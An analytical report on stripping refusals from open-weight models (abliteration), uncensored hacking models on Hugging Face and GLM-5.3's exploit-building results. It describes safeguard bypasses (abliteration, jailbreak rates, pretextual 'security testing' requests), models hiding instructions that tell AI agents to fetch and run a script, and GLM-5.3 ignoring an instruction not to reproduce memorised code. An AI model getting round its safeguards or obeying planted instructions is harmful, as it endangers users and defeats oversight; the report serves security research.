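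If malware requests behave similarly, Alice's comparison overstates what a criminal gains from abliteration, because someone who claims to be testing a company's defences might get an answer from the original model. A rise of 25 points would close around a third of the malware gap. The true effect could be larger or smaller, and the excuse may be especially plausible for malware because security professionals do write such code.

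Alice also gave the models no standing instructions, which may have had the opposite effect. Orr notes that safety instructions could have made the original models refuse more. Such instructions matter when a company runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot, but a person who runs the model privately decides what the instructions contain.

Alice also did not test for uplift, so its results do not show whether the modified models offered anything that a user could not have found online in the same time. Tech Against Terrorism did test for it, by running web searches equivalent to its requests and grading how far each model's answer went beyond what the searches found.

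### The Financial Times test

The FT published its article on 25 May 2026, and The Irish Times republished it in syndication as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The article draws on tests by the FT and Alice, and reports that modified models responded to requests involving malware, biological weapons and child exploitation. Unlike Alice's report, it doesn't give the number of requests or the compliance rates.

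The article's only specific example of malware comes from a modified version of Gemma 3, which "generated code to steal credit card information". The article does not describe the code, which could have been anything from a fake payment form to a program that searches a victim's computer. It also does not report that anyone ran the code, so this result, too, belongs at level 2.

The article also doesn't say how the original Gemma 3 responded to the same request. It would probably have refused, since the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered only four of the 110 requests in Alice's tests. The article doesn't say whether the modified version was the one in Alice's comparison.

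The FT used the same free tool as Alice to remove Llama 3.3's guardrails in less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware". The modified model then responded on topics that the original had refused to discuss. The article's example is about a poison, and the article mentions no malware from Llama 3.3.

### How much effort the modification took

Alice's experience was similar to the FT's. Orr modified all six models on one consumer machine in under an hour. The tool's author told the FT that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release.

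Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the FT that making the change once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could do it.

Alice's report does not fully support the $400 laptop claim, because it says the process needs a consumer graphics card, which many cheap laptops lack. For its test, Alice rented data-centre chips with 24 to 80 gigabytes of memory and ran the models on them in parallel. A home user doesn't need that speed and can run compressed versions of models on weaker machines, but Alice did not test how well the modified models performed there. The FT article does not describe the computer used or give the size of the Llama model, both of which affect how long the process takes.

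A user can avoid even this work by downloading one of the thousands of models that others have already modified. The time covers only the removal of refusals. The FT and Alice did not measure how long a beginner would need to get a working program from the model or to use that program against someone. Those steps gave the forum users studied by Hughes and colleagues the most trouble.

### How later articles changed the finding

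Several publications retold the FT's story within days, and some made the card-stealing code sound more impressive than the FT had. National Technology News' *Software tools can strip guardrails from AI models in ‘minutes’* kept the FT's wording that Gemma 3 had "generated code", but got the removal tool's name wrong.

A day after the FT's report, Curry (2026) wrote in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* that the models had responded to requests about "building malware to steal credit card data". "Malware" is a fair word for code with that purpose. However, Curry's sentence covers both Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, while the FT had linked the code only to Gemma 3.

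Landymore wrote in *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* that Gemma 3 had "created a virus". The word implies a finished product. A virus also copies itself from one file or computer to another, and nothing in the FT article suggests that the code could do so.

The law firm Akerman made the largest change in an alert to its clients. It wrote that the modified Llama 3.3 had answered requests that included "generating functional malware". The FT had given no example of malware from Llama 3.3 and had not called any code functional. Akerman mentioned Gemma 3's card-theft code separately, so a reader would conclude that both models had produced malware and that Llama 3.3's worked. Akerman also changed "without any specialist hardware" to "only a standard laptop".

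Alice's full report uses the word "functional" in its scoring rule. Akerman's list of sources includes the FT article but not that report, so the word probably did not come from there. The report would not support the claim anyway, because Alice tested a different Llama model and did not describe running the code it generated either.

None of these four publications reports a test of its own or says that anyone ran the code, so their stronger wording adds no evidence to the FT's report. The difference in wording matters to an organisation deciding how to protect itself, because Akerman's version describes a tool that an attacker could use the same day, while the FT's describes a model that no longer refuses requests but whose code may not work.

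### What Google, GitHub and Meta replied

Alice had not told Google, Meta or GitHub about its findings before it shared them with the FT. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often warn the maker first so that it can release a fix. A warning would have achieved less here because the developers cannot recall the copies of Gemma and Llama that people have already downloaded, and the technique had been public since 2024.

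Google did not dispute the results. It called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. Google did not say whether those evaluations include versions with the refusals removed, which matters because the original Gemma 3 refused almost everything Alice asked.

Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the FT that Meta assesses its models' capabilities before release, and does not release a version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy this person referred to, says that the assessments typically use a version of the model without safety measures, which is much closer to what a user of an abliterated model would have.

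However, the policy's threshold is far above anything in the FT article. The policy's cybersecurity section covers attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It lists the ability to write malware that reliably evades common detection software as one warning sign. Attackers must also be unable to cause the same harm with existing tools. A short program for stealing card details would not meet these conditions, even if it worked. Meta could therefore follow its policy and still release a model that writes such programs once someone removes its refusals.

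GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the removal tool, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It does not ban source code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, GitHub may also restrict access to such material in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring users to log in.

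These rules don't suit the removal tool well, because a rule about active attacks would hardly ever apply to it. The tool changes a model that the user has already downloaded. It contains no malware and attacks no computer. If the model later writes malware, it does so on a machine that GitHub cannot see.

### Alice's commercial interest

Alice benefits commercially from alarm about missing guardrails, the problem it measured. It tries to make developers' models misbehave before they are released, and it sells monitoring to companies that use AI. The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* reports that Alice's annual recurring revenue was approaching $100 million in August 2026.

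Alice's customers include Google, which makes Gemma, and Ynetnews' *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Alice also works with Nvidia, the maker of Nemotron. Alice therefore had some reason not to embarrass either company. But the published result does little to promote Nvidia's model, which had the best record of the six before modification and the worst afterwards.

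Other tests support the central finding. Tech Against Terrorism included two models without safety training in its pilot, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of its requests. Arditi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the technique removes most refusals. Alice's interest matters more for the claims that outsiders cannot check. Alice chose the requests and decided what counted as functional code, and its report includes none of the models' malware. Another security company could find out whether the programs work by running them in an isolated laboratory, but no such test of these models has appeared.

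## Modified models on Hugging Face that are offered for cyberattacks

Hugging Face hosts thousands of ready-made uncensored models that are free to download. Uploaders advertise some of them for hacking, and one model's creators claim that it has written working ransomware in their tests.

### How many there are

NPR reported in May 2026 that there were more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Its article draws on research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, gives a slightly higher figure for July.

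Three studies searched the site more systematically: *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues; *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), by Sokhansanj; and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. They mostly counted repositories, the pages that hold a model's files.

| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
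| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models judged uncensored from their descriptions and origins | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" in the name, tags or description | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories that a language model linked to the removal of safeguards | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three labels for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

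One modified model can appear in these totals many times. Many models are too large for a home computer's memory, so volunteers store the weights at lower precision and upload the result as a new repository. These compressed copies make up 8,164 of the repositories 10a Labs found and 8,647 of the models in the study by Lin and colleagues. Excluding copies, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models, and about 2,950 models remain in the other study. Neither NPR nor Stokel-Walker says whether the totals in their news reports include copies.

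The studies also define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues included unaltered models whose developers had never trained them to refuse. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary early release from Mistral AI, and their list also includes GPT-J 6B, the model behind the original WormGPT. The team trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 with safety training, then used it to label other models based on their descriptions, their training data and the models they came from. The team ran a random sample of 84 models that the classifier had labelled uncensored, and reports that all 84 were.

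Sokhansanj relied on keywords, including "roleplay" and "unlock", which can also describe a model whose refusals are intact. When Lin and colleagues tried keyword matching on models whose status they knew, it classified 74 percent correctly, against 99 percent for their own method. 10a Labs also began with keywords and found 17,727 repositories. It then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort them, which rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The company did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand.

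Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in mid-2025. It picked up that November, after the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates abliteration. 10a Labs estimates that people uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. By early 2026 the tool accounted for 54 percent of new ones. This fits NCITE's finding, reported by NPR, that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored in other ways. In the July 2025 data from Lin and colleagues, retrained models still outnumbered abliterated ones by 1,620 to 548, not counting compressed copies.

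### How many are meant for hacking

Few of these models have hacking as their stated purpose. Lin and colleagues searched the uploaders' tags and descriptions and found 413 models for offensive cybersecurity, or 3.6 percent of the total. They also found 807 for unrestricted programming, 3,446 for sexual role-play and 5,056 for uncensored content in general. A model could fall into several categories.

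These numbers describe how uploaders present their models. A general-purpose model without refusals may write a keylogger as readily as one with "hacking" in its name, and a hacking label doesn't make a model good at programming. In the 10a Labs study, 41 percent of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards.

Download figures are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because Hugging Face does not publish the number of separate users and one person may download the same model repeatedly, for instance each time they rent a new server. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, but had no figures for almost a tenth of the repositories. Twenty accounts were responsible for 86 percent of the downloads.

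### Why downloaded models answered less often than Alice's

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face on 49 unsafe requests, and the models complied with 74.1 percent on average. Five unmodified models complied with 18.8 percent. In Alice's tests, the compliance rate of five safety-trained models rose from 5.8 to 98 percent after modification.

Most of the modified models in Sokhansanj's test had no original counterpart there, so the 55-point difference between the averages for modified and unmodified models is not a safety gap in the usual sense. The unmodified average was also raised by one model that complied with 41 percent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 13 percent.

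Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, which raised the compliance rates, whereas Orr counted them as refusals. But Sokhansanj also counted gibberish and error messages as refusals, reasoning that safety training can prevent an intelligible answer. Modified models produced more errors than unmodified ones, probably because the modification had made them unstable, so this rule lowered their compliance rates more. Sokhansanj describes the increase in errors as relatively small, so it explains only part of the shortfall.

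The choice of requests also affected the results. None of the 49 asked for malware, and the closest were about phishing and breaking into government databases. Many dealt with discrimination, propaganda or breaches of Chinese and European rules. The modified models often refused to produce biased content, possibly because the people who retrain models pay less attention to that kind of refusal. But compliance with plainly harmful requests, such as those involving fraud, rose from nearly zero to over 75 percent.

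Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the models themselves. Alice modified all of its models with one recent tool. Sokhansanj tested models available on Hugging Face, which many people had modified using different methods, and their compliance varied widely.

Lin and colleagues also got a lower figure than Alice. In their tests, 12 abliterated models complied with 68 percent of 55 harmful requests, while the original models complied with 12.5 percent. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases, such as "harmful to human beings". They could therefore have counted a model as refusing when it gave a warning and then did what the user asked, and Alice's modified models often added such warnings.

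The results for malware requests were closer to Alice's. The 84 uncensored models in the sample complied with 89 percent of these requests, the highest rate for any of the 11 kinds of harm. Models with safety training complied with 30 percent of malware requests and 23 percent of all harmful requests. This supports the evidence from Alice's data that original models are less strict about malware than about most other subjects. But each model received only five malware requests. Two language models graded how harmful the answers were, and the study describes no test of whether any code ran.

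### Copies and the applications built on them

Uncensored models are hard to remove because deleting the original leaves its copies in place. According to 10a Labs, originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, often on other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

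One producer raises the average considerably. Its 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, and without it the average falls to about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and removing one of those would keep it from anyone who had not already downloaded it. Three accounts are responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of them, which had uploaded 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as further copies, but does not report how many.

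One AI company commissioned an uncensored model, and volunteers then uploaded 73 repackaged versions of it. 77 projects on GitHub used the model or the company's service, and at least one of them was an imitation of WormGPT.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on uncensored models. It classified 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Uncensored chatbots were the most common type, at 37 percent. The applications also included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators.

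The makers of the malware generators took existing uncensored models and added standing instructions, connections to other software and a user interface. One developer offers both a hacking chatbot and a malware generator. GitHub users had starred the chatbot 201 times and the generator 25 times, which suggests modest interest. 10a Labs does not report running any of the nine, so there is no evidence on whether they produce working malware.

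The 25 percent figure also depends heavily on who does the classifying. 10a Labs used a language model and did not check its accuracy. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub projects by hand. Of the 229 applications they confirmed, they judged only 14 malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling rather than hacking. Their search was earlier and narrower, so some of the difference may be real growth. But they also found that ten of 52 websites running on uncensored models offered help with hacking or malicious code.

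The number of models on Hugging Face is a poor measure of how many applications people build with them. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began before Weidmann's tool set off the surge in models. 10a Labs links the rise in applications to Ollama, a service that makes downloaded models easy to install. About 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and 30 percent of them use a single family of uncensored models.

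### Models advertised for attacks

Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face whose uploaders market them for offensive cybersecurity. They include modified versions of DeepSeek-4.1 and of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build working exploits. The creators of one GLM-5.3 version claim that in tests it generated working keyloggers, ransomware and brute-force tools, which guess passwords by trying huge numbers of them.

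The claim would belong at level 3 on the scale of evidence if the programs worked, but it comes from the people promoting the model, and Stokel-Walker does not describe seeing the programs or having anyone test them. Another uploader claims that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5 percent of harmful requests, which concerns only level 1.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed online, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

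### What the content policy forbids

According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

The first rule depends on purpose, which is difficult to establish for an abliterated model. Removing a model's refusals affects every subject, so the same change is useful to a novelist, a security tester and a criminal. The clearest evidence of purpose is the uploader's description, so an uploader could avoid the rule by deleting the word "offensive" from it without changing what the model can do. The October removal is consistent with enforcement based on descriptions, but other models with similar descriptions remained available.

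Those descriptions are ambiguous, because "offensive security" is also the normal term for attacks that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. A model built for that work needs many of the abilities that a criminal wants.

Applied literally, the second rule could cover far more than uncensored models, because many original models will also write malicious code when asked, as the tests by Alice and by Lin and colleagues showed. Hugging Face can also decide case by case to remove material that does not clearly break a listed rule. ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for such decisions.

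In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face argued that AI models are harder to moderate than static content because judging their risks takes in-depth analysis. It preferred to have users and uploaders settle conflicts together, with the company "intervening only when necessary". Lin and colleagues say the company acts on uncensored models only after users report them. In their data, 16.5 percent of the uncensored models carried a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

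### The dispute over hosting them

Weidmann rejects the idea that an abliterated model is a weapon. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals turns a model into "an answering machine", and he calls safety training censorship. In his NPR interview, he compared AI models to search engines and said criminals use them because they are tools. The comparison is weaker for malware than for questions whose answers are already online, because a capable model can write a new program to order, while a search engine can only find existing ones.

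His main argument is about power. A very small number of companies decide what their models may discuss, and he told NPR that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he argues, existing power structures will become permanent. He is also working to keep his tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

Weidmann says most demand for these models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Transformer investigation. The claim is hard to check because people run the models privately. The uploaders' descriptions suggest that entertainment is a larger use than either research or crime. There is also some criminal interest. NPR reports that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to someone who wanted AI to make scam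 calls.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, sees obvious risks in distributing the models freely and calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries about finished models being offered to everyone and suggests discussing this with Hugging Face. According to 何, he also acknowledges that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate software flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits do not outweigh the risks and that nobody can control a model after its release.

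Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. Users could then adapt a model to their needs without removing all its safeguards, which abliteration as most people now practise it doesn't allow. A security tester, for example, might need a model that discusses exploits but not one that also explains how to make nerve gas.

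### Malware hidden in the models

People who download these models can become victims themselves. A security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five models that carried malicious content (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). At least four of the five were presented as uncensored.

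Two of the models concealed a remote access trojan for Windows. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks on a user's computer) download and run a script from the internet. Düzgün attributes the five models to two actors.

The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads. Düzgün points out that the number of people affected may be lower, since Hugging Face does not count individuals. Downloading the trojan also did not infect a computer by itself. Users had to launch it, and the uploader did not add the text urging them to do so until the day of the scan. However, the scan could have missed other malware, because it looked for particular kinds of tampering in one file format.

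Attackers also use bait other than uncensored models. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and installed an infostealer on Windows computers. The repository had more than 200,000 recorded downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it, far more than the five models in Düzgün's scan combined.

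Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) by KIberblick, a German website about AI. That day, KIberblick found an exact copy of one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, where the page showed 173 downloads.

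## GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build working exploits

The only evidence that modified versions of GLM-5.3 have written working ransomware is the uploaders' own claims. The evidence on the original model is much better, because several organisations asked it for exploits and ran the code it produced. Their results are at level 3 on the scale of evidence. An exploit is only part of an attack, because the attacker still needs a program to use once inside, such as ransomware.

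### A release delayed by two weeks

Z.ai, a Beijing company whose Chinese name is Zhipu AI, developed GLM-5.3 and announced it on 14 August 2026. It had released an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in June. The two share a base model, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that all the improvement came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that part of this training was practice at security tasks in controlled environments.

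Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

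Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at security exploits.

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training remains in a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged in August that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after its release.

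GLM-5.3 is too large for most home computers. eWeek says it has 700 billion parameters and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says 320 billion, but even at the lower figure it is more than ten times as large as the largest model that Alice modified. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Someone without such hardware would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model.

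### Exploits that ran

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published the most detailed account of GLM-5.3's exploits on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports the results. The institute used ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code in web pages.

CAISI explains in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model receives, for each flaw, a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The model then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A scoring program runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. Results fall into five levels, and at the top level the exploit takes control of what V8 does next or runs code of the attacker's choice. The Japanese institute gave each model one attempt at each flaw.

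| Model | Type | Average score (of 16) | Flaws with a top-level exploit (of 41) | Flaws at the middle level or higher (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

In seven of GLM-5.3's eight top-level results, the exploit ran code of the attacker's choice. On 2 October the same institute had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had by then been public for about a month.

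GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points in its first run, well below GLM-5.2, because of how the institute had set up the test. The institute found from its logs that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. It changed how its software handled the model's earlier reasoning and repeated the test, and the average rose to 8.34. Other low scores may have similar causes. The institute warns that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since attackers can change the tools and information they give it.

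GLM-5.3's 41 attempts took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or $16.57 per flaw. The total works out to about $85 for each of the eight top-level results, failures included.

These exploits would not be enough to take over a computer through Chrome. The institute ran them against V8 alone, but a real browser also confines web code in a sandbox, so that a break-in does not expose the rest of the machine. The flaws were also old, and GLM-5.3 may have seen some of the public analyses, patches and exploits for them in training. The institute could not tell how much the model remembered and how much it worked out. The test did not ask it to find unknown flaws.

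Two other organisations got similar scores for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported 8.7 points and CAISI about 9.8, although CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. The results for GLM-5.2 are even closer. CAISI reported 21.4 percent of the available points and the Japanese institute 21.0 percent.

### Anthropic's comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had announced in April. They describe Mythos Preview as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had given access only to trusted defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar.

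Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the success rates as 12 and 14 percent, which match these counts if Mythos Preview also made 410 attempts.

A difference of 1.5 percentage points is too small for this test to detect. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the difference, is

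√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. By the usual 95 percent standard, the results are compatible with anything from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. The test therefore does not separate the two models, but it doesn't show that they are equal either. With a 6-point lead, Mythos Preview would succeed about half as often again as GLM-5.3. The calculation also treats every attempt as independent. If many of the attempts were repeated tries at the same flaws, the uncertainty could be larger.

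Results on ExploitBench don't consistently favor Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported earlier that Mythos Preview had run code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws, three times as many as GLM-5.3 managed in the Japanese test. But that total combines two versions of the test, so Mythos Preview had more chances. In CAISI's figures, GLM-5.3 scored higher, with about 61 percent of the points in September compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview in July. The September figure uses the best of three attempts, so these scores may not be comparable either.

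Mythos 5, a newer version of Anthropic's model, is clearly ahead of GLM-5.3 at developing attacks. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own results, in which Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. In a timed test of attack development, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130. GLM-5.3 did slightly better on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, where it scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent.

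Anthropic also found that a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, could assemble a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The figure comes from Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The Decoder. It is the price of one attack, so it is weak evidence of the average cost of a success. Still, the price is low, and a buyer without access to Mythos Preview could pay it.

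### How readily the original model helps

Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards that came with GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This compares the products as an attacker would find them, but filters may also have protected Claude, so it doesn't show whose refusal training is better.

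For some requests, an attacker may not need to bypass any safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the AI security company Irregular asked the official release of GLM-5.3, not a modified copy, to carry out 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them.

CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve writing exploits with no stated criminal purpose. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious.

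The finding that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two organisations tested different models with different requests. GLM-5.3 had also gone through a further round of training aimed at security skills, and Cao and colleagues found with other models that further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it.

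Modification therefore matters less for getting exploits from GLM-5.3 than it did for the models Alice tested. Someone who presents a request as security research may get a working exploit from the original, so removing refusals would mainly help with requests that state a criminal purpose. Free modified versions are available on Hugging Face, and Abliteration.ai sells a commercial one. CAISI did not test any modified version of GLM-5.2, and it describes its results on refusals as a lower limit on how easy misuse would be.

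The exploits in the Japanese institute's test also don't directly show what a modified copy can do. Arditi and colleagues measured small losses after abliteration, but on general knowledge tests and with much smaller models. Building an exploit can take hundreds of steps, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step could fail more often at the whole task. An attacker can avoid that risk by using the original model for requests it doesn't refuse.

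### Attacks with several stages

Irregular's simulated attacks required the model to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines and obtained the target data, writing and repairing its own scripts.

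This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3's result counts any scenario it completed at least once, so it may also have failed many times, which matters to an attacker if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, which is a reason to be careful with tests of bug finding. Sometimes the remembered code gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

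A model that remembers the clean version of a program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This would help much less with a flaw that was always in the program, because the remembered version would contain it too. Scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model finds undiscovered ones. Irregular has seen hosted models use their memory in the same way, so the problem is not unique to GLM-5.3.

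### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted models by counting the months between the release of a hosted model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. This lag is an estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can use the hosted model's abilities without the company's guardrails.

Before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the delay was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on 70 short security tasks ranging from beginner to expert level.

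AISI also placed the models in simulated company networks. One has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. The networks also lack defenders who might notice the intrusion.

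Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which combines security test results into an index. GLM-5.3 ranks first among open-weight models on that index.

| Source | Open-weight model | Hosted models at a similar level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
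| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September, as AsiaOne reports it | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best hosted models of the time | 6–7 months |

AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, a little over four months later. If GLM-5.3 is as close to Mythos Preview as Anthropic's test suggests, the delay was within AISI's estimated range despite the jump.

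ExploitBench scores rose abruptly between open-weight models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, scored 32 percent. GLM-5.3 then scored about 61 percent, though with the advantage of three attempts.

A few months' delay can mean a large difference in ability, because hosted models are improving quickly. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, yet it completed far fewer of Irregular's scenarios than GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a downloaded model doesn't have the best tools available, but the model may be good enough for attacking an organisation that is slow to repair known flaws.

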